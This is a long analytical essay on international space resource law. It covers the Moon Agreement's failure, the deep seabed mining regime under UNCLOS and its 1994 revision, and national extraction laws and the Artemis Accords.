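The negotiators had done little to prepare Congress. Hosenball did not recall an outside advisory group, although the Law of the Sea delegation had one from the private sector. He said discussions with congressional staff began in the spring of 1978. As a result, few people in Congress had studied the text when Ratiner began to attack it.

At the House hearing on 6 September 1979, he asked members to persuade President Carter to oppose even opening the treaty for signature. That failed, but the campaign spread quickly. According to Multinational Monitor's *Corporations Battle Moon Treaty* (1980), the aerospace company United Technologies ran a newspaper advertisement warning that the treaty would mean "socializing the moon". Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm* quotes an annoyed State Department aide who insisted that companies could still "make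 a buck off the moon".

The most damaging opposition came from Frank Church and Jacob Javits, the senior Democrat and senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. On 30 October 1979, they wrote to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance that the resource provisions could act as a practical moratorium on private investment and put the United States at a disadvantage to the Soviet Union. Time described both men as liberals, so the State Department could not dismiss their objections as purely right-wing. Their committee would consider the treaty before the full Senate, where ratification would need a two-thirds vote. By March 1980, Henson could name five committee members with serious reservations, including Church and Javits, but no member of Congress who had publicly supported the treaty.

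The administration responded with a review by several agencies, including the State and Defense Departments and NASA. Officials first aimed to decide by 30 May 1980. At the July hearings, Owen did not expect a decision until the following year. Carter lost the election to Ronald Reagan in November.

The review never produced its report, according to a State Department lawyer cited in *UN Moon Treaty Falling to US Opposition Groups* (L5 News, 1982), a reprint of a 1981 trade magazine article. Reagan's officials called the treaty a "dead issue" but did not formally reject it. His first secretary of state, Alexander Haig, had come from United Technologies. The United States put its rejection on record in a 2020 executive order.

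L-5 members took most of the credit for this outcome. They deserve much of it for 1979 and 1980, when Carter might otherwise have signed. But Reagan also opposed the Law of the Sea Treaty, partly because it limited seabed production and required revenue sharing. He would probably not have signed the Moon Agreement even if nobody had campaigned against it.

### Soviet and Chinese reasons

Church and Javits feared that the Agreement would favour the Soviet Union, and some other opponents saw it as a Soviet text. A State Department official told Multinational Monitor that this was strange, because only the Soviet refusal to accept common heritage had held up the treaty for the previous four years.

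The Soviet Union had both legal and practical objections. Its delegates argued that only states could have rights under international law, so "mankind" could not own or inherit anything, and that nobody could inherit what had never had an owner. In 1976 they also rejected, on practical grounds, the idea that a body above states should direct activities in space. One delegate later explained that the basic purpose of the 1971 Soviet draft had been to keep rules on resources out of the treaty. The L-5 Society wanted much the same thing on this point.

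Fukushima and Akiyama argue that the major space powers did not ratify the Agreement because they had been compelled to accept terms that did not fully reflect their interests. This fits the Soviet Union better than the United States. To reach consensus, the Soviet delegation gave way on common heritage, on covering other celestial bodies and on some of the reporting duties. Hosenball told the senators that the United States had given up only part of its demand for advance notice of missions. American opposition grew mostly after the talks had ended and came from people who had not taken part in them.

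It is less clear why the Soviet Union did not sign a text that its delegates had praised. An unnamed official in the UN's outer space division told Multinational Monitor in 1980 that the Soviet Union would sign as soon as the United States did, and that another 20 or 30 countries would follow. This is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible because the Soviet Union had little reason to report on its lunar missions under a treaty that did not bind its main rival. If the official was right, the American refusal explains much of the Soviet one. Russia has not joined the agreement since.

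China was not a member of COPUOS when delegates agreed on the text in 1979, and it became an observer only in 1980, so it neither shaped Article 11 nor had a chance to block it in the committee. It has never signed the Agreement, but this may be because it sees no advantage in accepting duties that the United States and Russia have avoided, rather than because it objects to common heritage.

### Who joined, and who left

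The status list for the UN General Assembly text had 17 parties in January 2025. They joined slowly:

| Years | New parties |
|---|---|
| 1981–1984 | Philippines, Uruguay, Chile, Netherlands, Austria |
| 1986–1993 | Pakistan, Australia, Mexico, Morocco |
| 2001–2006 | Kazakhstan, Belgium, Peru, Lebanon |
| 2012–2018 | Türkiye, Saudi Arabia (until 2024), Kuwait, Venezuela, Armenia |

France, Guatemala, India and Romania signed the Moon Agreement between 1980 and 1982 but never ratified it. India did not ratify even though it had once wanted a stricter treaty that would forbid mining until the regime existed. It now has its own lunar programme. Venezuela said in 1980 that it would sign only after the United States did, but it joined in 2016 although the United States had still not signed.

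In 1994 the General Assembly considered whether to review the Agreement, but neither a revision nor a review conference followed. The Agreement had only nine parties at the time. No spacecraft had made a soft landing on the Moon since 1976, so the parties could hardly say that mining was about to become feasible.

Saudi Arabia gave notice of withdrawal from the Moon Agreement on 5 January 2023 and left a year later. No state had previously withdrawn from any of the five UN space treaties, according to McGill University's *The Moon Agreement*. The notice came less than six months after the country signed the Artemis Accords, the US-led, non-binding principles for exploring the Moon.

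The UN's entry on Saudi Arabia's withdrawal gives no reason for it. Finnigan (2023), who welcomed the decision, suggests that Article 11 may have been the cause. In *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia's withdrawal from the Moon Agreement*, Listner found the move unsurprising because the country wanted to build up its space industry and had joined the Artemis Accords. The timing suggests a connection, but signing the Accords did not oblige any state to leave the Agreement. *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty* (Forczyk) lists Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands, all parties to the Agreement, among the Accords' first 33 signatories.

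Australia and the Netherlands evidently believe they can honour both texts. This position is defensible if the Agreement allows mining before the regime exists, because the two countries can then support extraction now while still owing the other parties a serious effort to set up the regime. The position is much harder to defend if the Agreement imposes a moratorium. Their conduct is therefore modest evidence that at least some parties do not think the Agreement imposes one.

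### The case for the Agreement today

People who still defend the treaty can point out that it fixes little in advance. In 2010, Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland interpreted Article 11 largely as Owen had before the Senate. If they are right, the parties are free to design something quite unlike the seabed authority that Ratiner feared. In 1981 Mark Hopkins, a vice president of the L-5 Society, proposed as a compromise a governing body for space resources in which a country's votes would match its investment. Article 11 does not rule out such a body, provided that it also shares some benefits with the other parties.

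Defenders can also argue that states can agree on sensible rules only before any of them has a particular interest to protect, a view that Frosch described to the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation but did not share. In 1979 nobody knew who would mine the Moon or where. A government that has already licensed a mine at the lunar south pole will judge every proposed rule by its effect on that mine.

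This is a good argument for agreeing on some regime early, but a weaker one for using the Moon Agreement, because the parties could bind only themselves. The benefits they shared would come mainly from their own mines, while competitors licensed in the United States, China or Russia would owe nothing. A party that became serious about lunar mining would then have a reason to withdraw, as Saudi Arabia did, and Article 20 requires only one year's notice. In the crater example, if A belonged to the Agreement and its terms became expensive, the company could move without waiting for A to withdraw and apply for a licence from a state that had never joined.

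## The deep seabed: a common heritage regime that was built

States have built a common heritage regime for minerals only once, for the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. The most sought-after resource there is polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Many of them lie in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico.

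Ratiner predicted in 1979 that a lunar regime would copy the seabed rules. States have since rewritten many of those rules, and the United States, which never joined the seabed regime, is deciding whether to let a company mine without following them.

### The system of 1982

Part XI of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea governs mining on the international seabed. Article 137 vests all rights in the resources "in mankind as a whole" and has the International Seabed Authority act on mankind's behalf (United Nations, 1982). Nobody may acquire rights over the minerals, even after they are brought aboard a ship, except under Part XI. For its parties, Part XI settles who owns extracted resources and whether mining may start before a regime exists, two questions the Moon Agreement leaves open.

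The Authority is based in Kingston, Jamaica. Every party to the convention is automatically a member, so it has more than 170 members, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026), a report on the July meetings. All members sit in the Assembly. The Council has 36 seats, some reserved for large consumers of the metals, large investors, large exporters and developing countries with special interests. A private company needs a member state to sponsor it, and that state must help make sure the company follows the rules.

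Part XI kept the earlier draft's two-site rule, which delegates call the "parallel system". The applicant hands over its survey data for both sites before the Authority chooses one to reserve. Because the applicant doesn't know which site it will keep, it has little to gain from an unfair split. The reserved site goes to developing countries or to the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company, and neither has to pay for the first survey.

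The 1982 text also required states to lend the Enterprise half the cost of its first mine without interest and to guarantee its borrowing for the other half. If the Enterprise could not buy suitable equipment on the open market, contractors had to supply it with their own technology on fair commercial terms.

A production ceiling protected countries with mines on land. For up to 25 years, seabed nickel production could not exceed the growth in world demand over roughly the five years before commercial mining began, plus 60 per cent of the growth after that.

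### How the 1994 Agreement won over most industrial states

The United States, the United Kingdom and West Germany refused to sign the convention. Other industrial countries signed but did not ratify. By late 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to enter into force a year later, nearly all from developing countries. Those countries were about to run an Authority without most of the states that had mining technology or could pay for it.

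Negotiators therefore rewrote much of Part XI before it took effect. Although its title refers only to implementation, the resulting *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) prevails wherever the two texts conflict, and a state that now joins the convention accepts both. The UN General Assembly resolution that adopted the agreement urged states to apply it provisionally from 16 November 1994, the day the convention entered into force.

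| Subject | Part XI in 1982 | After the 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Ceiling linked to world nickel demand | No ceiling, but limits on subsidies |
| Technology | Contractors must supply it to the Enterprise on request | General duty to cooperate |
| The Enterprise | States finance its first mine | No duty to finance it; it starts through joint ventures |
| Fees | $1 million a year from the start of a contract | Annual fee only once commercial production starts |
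| Power in the Authority | Assembly sets general policy | Assembly needs the Council's collaboration |
| Changing the system | Three quarters of the parties could eventually bind the rest | That procedure no longer applies |

The last change mattered particularly to the United States, because under the old text other countries could have altered its obligations without the Senate's consent. The Assembly can still review the system at any time on the Council's recommendation, according to a summary by Ecolex, a database of environmental law.

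The agreement also gave industrial states a way to block decisions. The Council tries to reach consensus, but if it votes on a matter of substance, a majority of any one of its main interest groups can block the decision. The group of large consumers has four members, so three of them can do this. One of the four seats is reserved for the United States, as the country that had the largest economy in 1994, if it joins. When the Assembly elected Italy to the group in July 2026, Italy agreed to give up its place if the United States became a member.

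Germany, Japan, France, the United Kingdom, Russia and China joined in the 1990s. The agreement kept the common heritage principle, the Authority, the reserved sites and the duty to share benefits, so these states evidently objected more to particular costs and powers than to common heritage. This is the best evidence that states can amend such a regime to attract powerful countries.

The seabed was a favourable case, though. The convention also covers navigation, fishing and coastal waters, which gave governments reasons to join unrelated to mining. Commercial mining looked distant in 1994, so developing countries gave up little immediate income.

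The United States stayed out, although it had pressed hardest for changes and the 1994 Agreement met most of its stated objections. It signed the Agreement, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate together with the convention, but the full Senate has never voted on either. Türkiye, Israel and Venezuela, which had also voted against the convention in 1982, stayed out too, for reasons that had little to do with seabed mining.

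Parties to the Moon Agreement could use the same device to rewrite Article 11. Doing so would be simpler in one respect, because there is no lunar authority to reform, but they would have no navigation rights or fishing zones to offer in exchange.

### Mining rules that are still unfinished

The Authority adopted rules for exploring nodules in 2000 and for two other kinds of deposit in 2010 and 2012. By July 2026 it had issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), published by the campaign group Center for Biological Diversity. These contracts do not allow commercial mining, which requires separate exploitation regulations that the Council is still negotiating.

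The 1994 negotiators foresaw that members might delay such rules indefinitely. Section 1(15) of the annex, in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (2019), contains what delegates call the two-year rule. A state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can ask the Council to finish the regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the plan under existing rules and principles. Lawyers disagree about whether those words oblige the Council to approve the plan.

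Nauru, called Naoero in recent official documents, invoked the rule in the summer of 2021. It sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian business that wants to mine nodules. The deadline passed in July 2023 without regulations. In July 2026, delegates were still discussing what should be in place before the first mining application, so nobody has tested how the Council would handle one.

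A year earlier, the Council had finished its second reading of the draft, but the text was still "heavily bracketed", according to IISD's *ISA Council to Engage in Intersessional Work on Deep Sea Mining Code* (2025). At the July 2026 meeting, members worked from a third revision. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports progress on pilot mining and on rules against monopolies. Members still disagree on many points, including how to price environmental damage and what rights nearby coastal states should have.

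By the end of that session, 46 countries had called for a moratorium or a precautionary pause, mainly because scientists know so little about deep-sea life and how mining would affect it. China, by contrast, argued that finishing the regulations would be the most effective response to countries that act alone.

Members also have not agreed how to share the proceeds. The Authority's Finance Committee is comparing direct payments to states with a "common heritage fund" that states would apply to for money. There may be little to distribute either way. Oceans North, a conservation group, cited an economic study in which mines on land would lose $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed production, far more than the Authority would earn that year. Part XI also promises help to developing countries that suffer such losses. The commission meant to plan this help has no members yet, because the Council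 could not agree in July on how to elect them.

The Enterprise has an interim director-general and a budget of $794,500 for 2027 and 2028 combined. It can study joint ventures and comment on draft rules with these resources, but it cannot mine.

For much of the 44 years since 1982, few companies were pressing for mining rules, so it would be unfair to count the whole period as time spent writing them. Nauru's request is a better starting point because the country's contractor said it was nearly ready. More than five years later, the Council has not finished the rules. Jakhu and colleagues' guess of 10 to 20 years for a lunar regime therefore looks reasonable, especially as the lunar negotiators would start with four broad purposes and no institution.

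The chair of the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, the expert body that reviews contractors' work, told the Council that many contractors had spent much less on exploration than they had projected. The contractors blamed the delay in issuing regulations. They have an interest in blaming the regulator, but their explanation is consistent with Ratiner's expectation that uncertainty would discourage investment.

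### The American route around the Authority

The United States has had its own seabed mining law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, since 1980. It allows the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license American companies in international waters, but disclaims any American sovereignty over the seabed. The law was little used for most of its history.

In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would apply to mine under this law. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, replied that any unilateral mining would violate international law. On 24 April, President Trump signed an order, the White House's *Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (2025), which directed NOAA to speed up licences and permits for areas beyond national jurisdiction. Yet even this order asked officials to report on the feasibility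 of an international benefit-sharing mechanism for minerals from those areas, although the request does not commit the United States to sharing benefits.

The company's applications have since moved forward:

- In December 2025, NOAA gave notice of two applications for exploration licences in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone.
- In March 2026, the company replaced one of them with a combined application to explore and to mine commercially. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), the official notice of 19 August, found that it contained all the required information and opened it to public comment.
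- By late September, NOAA had certified an exploration application from the company. This was presumably the other one, since comments on the combined application were still open. Two conservation groups sued, and the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) complains that NOAA had not let the public see the relevant documents.
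- On 9 November, the company said it expected a decision on the combined application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, writes that the United States "has begun to license" commercial recovery in the zone. This is an overstatement if it means that NOAA has issued a mining permit, since the company was still waiting for one in November. The leases that Tomassoni (2026) describes in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* are separate, because they cover American federal waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction.

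At the July meetings, the Authority's members unanimously reaffirmed that it alone may regulate mining on the international seabed. Russia, China and the African Group were among those concerned that applications made outside the treaty covered about 80,000 square kilometres of reserved sites. The United States, which attends as an observer, replied that it had approved nothing so far and that its rules had strong environmental standards.

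Members found it harder to agree on what to do. Carvalho's office proposed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a court within the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, for an advisory opinion. One draft question was whether the ban on appropriating the seabed had become customary law and so bound the United States too. Others concerned members' duties not to recognise claims to the seabed or to minerals from it. Russia supported the request and China supported it in principle, but many others thought the questions were too broad or premature. The Assembly postponed the matter until 2027, with Malta to lead work on better questions. The proposal suggests some doubt about the law, although Carvalho had earlier been certain that unilateral mining would be illegal.

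The Authority has more power over companies that hold its contracts. In 2025 the Council ordered an inquiry into whether any contractors were breaching their obligations, and the commission singled out two. NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining, both subsidiaries of The Metals Company, brought cases against the Authority before the Chamber. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes these as the first contentious cases brought there.

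NORI asked the judges to suspend the inquiry. ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026) reports that they did not do so, but unanimously ordered the Authority to respect due process and explain its questions. Two days after the order, the Council began considering NORI's request to extend its exploration contract, and agreed to it. Several members stressed that the extension did not prejudge the inquiry. Greenpeace objected that data NORI had gathered under its contract with the Authority had helped its parent company apply in the United States, a route that bypasses the Authority.

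The regime has therefore not stopped the United States from processing applications. No mine has opened so far, but this is weak evidence that the regime restrains mining, because American procedure and the difficulty of the work could explain it equally well. For now, decisions by NOAA and the American courts are the most likely to delay the company.

Mathlouthi argues that customary law requires even a country outside the convention to prevent pollution and to assess environmental effects before it allows mining. The argument is plausible, and sediment from a licensed mine can drift into other areas. But these duties would govern how the United States mines, without requiring it to share the proceeds or leave the reserved sites alone.

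### Where the comparison with the Moon breaks down

Some differences from the seabed would make lunar rules easier to write. The Moon has no known life, so the main reason for the proposed moratorium on seabed mining does not apply there. Owen also pointed out in 1980 that lunar ice would not compete with mines on Earth.

Sharing out sites would be harder. Nodules lie across enormous plains, where a surveyor can mark out two areas of similar value. In the crater example, A's company would have to find a second crater with as much ice and equally good sunlight nearby, then let an international body choose between them. There may be too few such craters for every applicant to offer a pair.

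A lunar regime would also have less leverage over outsiders. A seabed miner has to bring its metal ashore, and it may need a ship, a smelter or a buyer from a country that belongs to the Authority. Members could refuse if they decided Article 137 forbids them to recognise the miner's title. But a company that turns lunar ice into fuel could sell it on the Moon to another operator from its own country, without needing anything from the states that object.

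## Whether taking resources counts as appropriation: national laws and the Artemis Accords

A company can sell lunar fuel only if its customer accepts that the company owns it. At least four countries have passed laws that provide for such ownership: the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan. All four are parties to the Outer Space Treaty, so their laws depend on reading Article II as banning ownership of the Moon but allowing ownership of resources extracted from it.

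### The argument that extraction is lawful

The argument for this reading has four steps:

- Article II forbids the appropriation of territory, meaning outer space and celestial bodies as places.
- Material that a miner has removed is no longer part of that territory.
- International law already makes this distinction on the high seas, where a crew owns its fish although no state owns the water.
- Governments have treated lunar samples as property since 1969.

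Opponents dispute the claim that Article II covers only territory, because its ban ends with the words "by any other means". That phrase broadens the banned methods of appropriation, but the ban still applies only to outer space and the celestial bodies in it. The objection therefore works only if ice extracted from the Moon is still part of a celestial body, which is itself disputed.

The drafting history supports the opponents more. Pershing (2019) argues in *Interpreting the Outer Space Treaty's Non-Appropriation Principle* that the drafters meant to ban nearly all appropriation, including of extracted resources. In August 1966 the Belgian delegate noted that several delegations took "non-appropriation" to cover private-law property titles as well as sovereignty, and apparently no one disputed this. The French delegate welcomed a ban on any claim of "sovereignty or property rights in space".

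These statements are good evidence against the argument that a company may own part of the Moon because Article II bans only "national" appropriation. They are weaker evidence about extracted ice, since neither delegate mentioned removed material. As early as 1969, the space lawyer Stephen Gorove noticed that the treaty did not say whether "celestial bodies" included the minerals mined from them. He thought the drafters had assumed that they did.

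The Canadian Bar Association's *Equity in the Space Frontier* raises a practical objection to the claim that removal separates material from territory: mining needs some right to exclude other people. Supporters of the claim can answer that Article IX already protects the pit itself, though not the reserves that Schmitt wanted secured for a mine's later years.

Supporters also cite the words "in place" in the Moon Agreement. Pershing notes that nobody challenged the American delegates when they said these words allowed private property in extracted resources. The delegates were discussing a different treaty, so this is only modest evidence about the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. But if most governments had thought Article II of the 1967 treaty already prohibited such property, at least one would probably have objected.

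The fishing comparison is less helpful than it looks, because the 1958 Convention on the High Seas expressly lists fishing among the freedoms of the sea, whereas the Outer Space Treaty refers only to "use". Fish stocks can also replenish themselves, unlike ice that has lain in a crater for billions of years. Seabed nodules are a closer match, and the Law of the Sea Convention prevents its parties from owning them outside the International Seabed Authority's system. Supporters can fairly reply that states had to write a specific rule about minerals to get that result, which suggests that a ban on claiming the seabed would not have been enough.

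The lunar samples are better evidence. The US government holds 842 pounds (382 kilograms) of lunar material, and NASA calls the Apollo samples government property. The Soviet Union treated its samples the same way, and private buyers later acquired some of them. China brought back its first samples in 2020.

Opponents reply that these were small quantities taken for science, which Article I separately protects. Their point about science is reasonable, but the quantity should not matter because Article II sets no minimum. If removing material were appropriation, even a single kilogram would break the rule. The Apollo rocks also belong to a government, which makes them look more like "national" appropriation than anything a company might dig up.

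Another objection is that state A, in the crater example, has no rights over the ice in the ground and so seems to have none to give its company. If A's law can turn that ice into property anyway, A appears to be acting as sovereign of the crater.

Defenders answer that A is only regulating its own nationals, as it does when it licenses fishing boats, and that Article VI requires it to authorise what they do. In the American law, Congress also disclaimed sovereignty over any celestial body. This answer works if A's law only settles which claims to extracted ice A's courts will recognise, but not if A reserves the crater for one company and enforces the reservation against B's citizens.

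Russian law may come closer to that line than the American statute does. *The Artemis Accords* (Deplano, 2021) quotes a provision that allows rules in a minimal zone around a Russian space object. These rules also bind foreign organisations and citizens.

*Space Mining*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, applies the usual rules of treaty interpretation and concludes that the American position is "at least tenable", since the treaty does not specifically address mining. That conclusion is, if anything, too cautious for a mine that takes a small part of a large body. The treaty bans claims to places, states have owned lunar material for more than half a century, and the opposing view depends heavily on what delegates in 1966 may have assumed.

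### Cases where the distinction breaks down

The distinction between material and territory works fairly well for ice in the crater example, because the crater remains after the company leaves.

A company that covers the sunlit ridge above the crater with solar panels removes nothing, so it cannot argue that it owns only what it has extracted. It has to rely on the general freedom to use space. If the panels stay for forty years and leave no room for anyone else, the treaty's words "by means of use or occupation" describe this use of the ridge much better than they describe extracting the ice.

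The distinction between owning extracted material and owning the body it came from is harder to apply to a small asteroid. Suppose a company grinds up an asteroid ten metres across and sells all of it. If each tonne becomes the company's property on removal, the company ends up owning the entire asteroid without having claimed it. If the company instead put a bag around the asteroid and towed it away, it would control the whole body before extracting anything.

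One could argue that such a rock is not a "celestial body", a term the treaty does not define. This is plausible for a boulder but much less so for Bennu, an asteroid about 500 metres wide that NASA has sampled. A more practical defence is that small asteroids are so numerous that consuming one leaves plenty for others. That is a good reason to tolerate the practice, but the argument has no basis in the wording of Article II.

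The defence fails completely when an operator consumes a whole planet. Some writers have imagined dismantling Mercury to build enormous numbers of solar collectors. If an operator could own the planet one tonne at a time, Article II would not stop it from taking all of Mercury, and the right of free access to "all areas of celestial bodies" would have nothing left there to apply to. It is more sensible to read Article II as treating the consumption of a whole planet as appropriation "by means of use", even if nobody declares sovereignty.

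Extraction becomes appropriation somewhere between mining a crater and consuming a whole planet, but the treaty gives no fraction or other test for where. Past collection of Moon rocks doesn't establish one either, because no state has ever removed enough material to change a celestial body noticeably.

### What national laws provide

| Country | Law | What an operator gets |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, Title IV (2015) | The right to own, use and sell resources it has obtained |
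| Luxembourg | Law of 20 July 2017 | Ownership of space resources, with ministerial authorisation for the mission |
| United Arab Emirates | Federal law on the space sector (2019) | Permits to extract, acquire and trade resources, on terms set by the cabinet |
| Japan | Space resources act (2021) | Ownership of what it extracts under an approved plan |

These provisions create resource rights, which are rights over material already extracted. They do not give a company title to a crater or an asteroid, or require it to share its proceeds with other countries.

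The American law, which was the first, entitles citizens to the resources they obtain "in accordance with applicable law, including the international obligations of the United States". Kfir and Perry (2016) defend it by arguing that Congress drafted it carefully to comply with the country's treaty obligations and that government agencies vetted it. The wording protects the United States from the charge of openly defying the treaty, but it also makes the right conditional. If Article II prohibits owning extracted ice, the statute gives a company no right to it. Pershing is therefore too confident in writing that American companies can be sure their profits are "firmly legal" at home.

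Luxembourg's parliament voted 55 to 2 for a less guarded law, whose first article states that space resources "can be appropriated". The official commentary treats this as compatible with the Outer Space Treaty and says the law's purpose is to give companies legal certainty.

Not all other governments accepted this approach. Deplano cites an objection at the COPUOS Legal Subcommittee in 2017 to states acting alone for the benefit of their own companies, and to "flag of convenience" arrangements, in which a company picks the country with the most lenient rules. The second concern is realistic, because a company that dislikes one country's conditions can set up a subsidiary in another, and small countries have a reason to compete for its business.

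### Executive Order 13914 and the purchase of lunar soil

On 6 April 2020, President Trump signed Executive Order 13914 on the recovery and use of space resources. In it he declared that the United States does not view outer space as a global commons and does not consider the Moon Agreement an effective or necessary guide to commercial activity. He also instructed the secretary of state to object whenever another state or an international organisation treats the Agreement as customary law.

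That instruction was meant to protect the United States in case common heritage became customary law, since a state that objects consistently while a customary rule is forming can usually avoid being bound by it.

*The Artemis Accords*, a critical essay published in Modern Diplomacy before the final text of the Accords came out, says the order showed that the United States intended to mine the Moon without any international agreement. This is inaccurate. The order rejected the Moon Agreement and the idea behind it, but it also directed officials to seek joint statements and arrangements with other countries.

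NASA then tried to create a precedent. In September 2020 it offered to buy small amounts of lunar soil from companies that collected it, and in December it signed contracts with four companies at prices from $1 to $15,000. The companies did not have to bring the soil back to Earth. According to *Space Mining*, the stated purpose was to create "subsequent practice", meaning conduct by a treaty's parties that can later be used as evidence of what the treaty means.

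Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, points out that two of the sellers were the Japanese company ispace and its Luxembourg subsidiary. Their contracts are more useful as precedent than purely American ones would be, because they involve companies from two other countries that recognise ownership of extracted resources. But ispace's landers crashed in April 2023 and June 2025, so neither could deliver any soil. An unfulfilled contract is weaker evidence of accepted practice than a completed sale that other governments have had a chance to protest.

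### What the Artemis Accords provide

Eight countries signed the Artemis Accords on 13 October 2020. The number of signatories reached 59 by December 2025 (Sandler) and 76 by late September 2026 (Dooren, 2026, *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories*). Uzbekistan became the 77th on 19 October (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*).

NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020) is a "political commitment" about civil activities by the signatories' space agencies on the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids. Signatories also agree to ensure that "entities acting on" their behalf comply, which would include a contractor digging ice for NASA. The Accords do not clearly cover a company that mines for its own customers.

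In Section 10 of the Artemis Accords, the signatories affirm that extracting space resources is not "inherently" the kind of national appropriation that Article II of the Outer Space Treaty prohibits. The word "inherently" rules out the view that all extraction is illegal but leaves open the possibility that some is, such as consuming a whole asteroid. The signatories also commit to informing the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists about their extraction, but not to sharing the proceeds.

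Section 11 introduces safety zones. A safety zone is the area where an operation, or an accident during it, "could reasonably cause harmful interference". The main rules are these:

- The zone's size should reflect the operation and its environment, using accepted science and engineering.
- The zone should change as the operation changes, and end when it ends.
- The signatory should promptly notify the other signatories and the UN Secretary-General when it sets up, alters or ends a zone.
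- Other signatories commit to respecting "reasonable" zones, which includes giving notice and coordinating before they operate inside one.
- The signatory that maintains a zone must explain the basis for it if another signatory asks, and must respect free access to all areas of celestial bodies.

Modern Diplomacy's essay warned that safety zones would work as exclusive economic zones, especially if "harmful interference" came to include commercial harm. The final text partly meets this criticism. A zone is not supposed to keep out a competitor just for being one, and in principle B could enter after coordinating with A.

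The concern is still reasonable for a long operation. A mine could keep its safety zone for the thirty years it runs, and the Accords appoint no one to decide whether the zone is larger than necessary. In a narrow crater, even a zone based on an honest estimate of how far dust and debris might fly could cover most of the ice. The company would then have something close to a priority right, which is an exclusive or first claim to extract at a place for a limited time, although nobody had granted it one.

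If A and B have both signed, and the company is working for A's space agency, B should contact A before sending in its rover, and A should be ready to show how it calculated the zone. These expectations are more definite than the general duty to consult in the Outer Space Treaty. If B has not signed, it has not committed to respecting the zone, and A can rely only on Article IX of that treaty.

### China, Russia and their lunar station

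In May 2020 Dmitry Rogozin, then head of Russia's space agency, responded that Russia would not accept any attempt "to privatize the Moon", which he called illegal. Later that year he described a key part of the Accords as too centred on the United States. China said less, though Deplano reports that it disapproved of the unilateral American approach. American law prevents NASA from working normally with Chinese agencies, so China could not have joined the Artemis programme simply by signing the Accords.

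In March 2021 China and Russia signed a memorandum on an International Lunar Research Station, which China now plans to launch in the 2030s. At the end of 2024 the project had 13 partner countries, including Russia, and none of them had signed the Accords, according to the American Institute of Physics. Thailand and Senegal, which had both made agreements with the Chinese project, have now signed the Accords as well. France, Italy, Sweden and Switzerland, which are also signatories, have supplied instruments for Chinese lunar missions.

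China has its own plans for lunar mining, and the Chinese-Russian station's aims include research on using lunar materials, so it would be wrong to treat the project as opposed to extraction. In 2021 China joined the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, in stressing that space activities should benefit all states and take account of developing countries' needs, a position compatible with mining. It is unclear whether Rogozin's remark about "privatizing the Moon" was an objection to owning ice or only to owning land.

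Their main objection seems to be that the United States and its partners are settling the meaning of a shared treaty among themselves. Indonesia went further in 2021 and told COPUOS that common heritage applies to space resources, even though it has never joined the Moon Agreement. Delegates in the UN working group are still looking for wording that all these governments can accept.

### Whether a right to extract has become customary law

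Pershing argues that Article II originally banned owning extracted resources and that states then changed the rule through their conduct. They kept lunar samples as property, did not protest the American interpretation of "in place", and began to enact laws like those of 2015 and 2017. She adds that most legal scholars now accept ownership of extracted material. She does not think the short history of this practice defeats her argument, because the International Court of Justice has accepted that custom can form quickly.

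The conduct she describes was fairly weak evidence of custom. The samples were scientific, only two countries had passed laws, and nobody had mined anything for sale. In *The Customary Status of the Outer Space Treaty*, Perry (2017) argues that state practice is generally too limited to establish custom for all celestial bodies, which is a problem for any rule meant to cover both the Moon and distant asteroids.

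The evidence has grown since then, mostly because of the Accords. In 2021, Deplano gave them little weight as an interpretation of Article II, partly because only eight of the treaty's 110 parties had signed. The Accords now have 77 signatories and the treaty has 118 parties, so up to about two thirds of the parties may have signed, and the objection about numbers is much weaker.

Her other objections still hold. Section 10 gives no guidance on how much a state may extract or by what means. Later practice counts as an authoritative interpretation of a treaty only if it establishes the parties' agreement, and Russia and China have not agreed. Deplano considers the rules on safety zones clearer and more likely to develop into accepted practice, though for now she treats them only as a supplementary aid to interpretation.

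The signatures are also uncertain evidence of what governments think the law is, because countries must accept the Accords before they can work with NASA on the Artemis programme. Some governments probably had no firm opinion about Article II and signed to get a seat on a mission or contracts for their companies. Stephan Hobe, who co-wrote the 2010 defence of the Moon Agreement, described the Accords as an American attempt to legitimise a departure from the Outer Space Treaty.

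Sandler's description of the customary basis for extraction as "narrow and contested" is therefore still accurate, despite the signatures added since. But the claim of custom is essential only if the treaty originally prohibited extraction, as Pershing thinks. If Article II never covered removed material, states were always free to extract it within the treaty's other limits.

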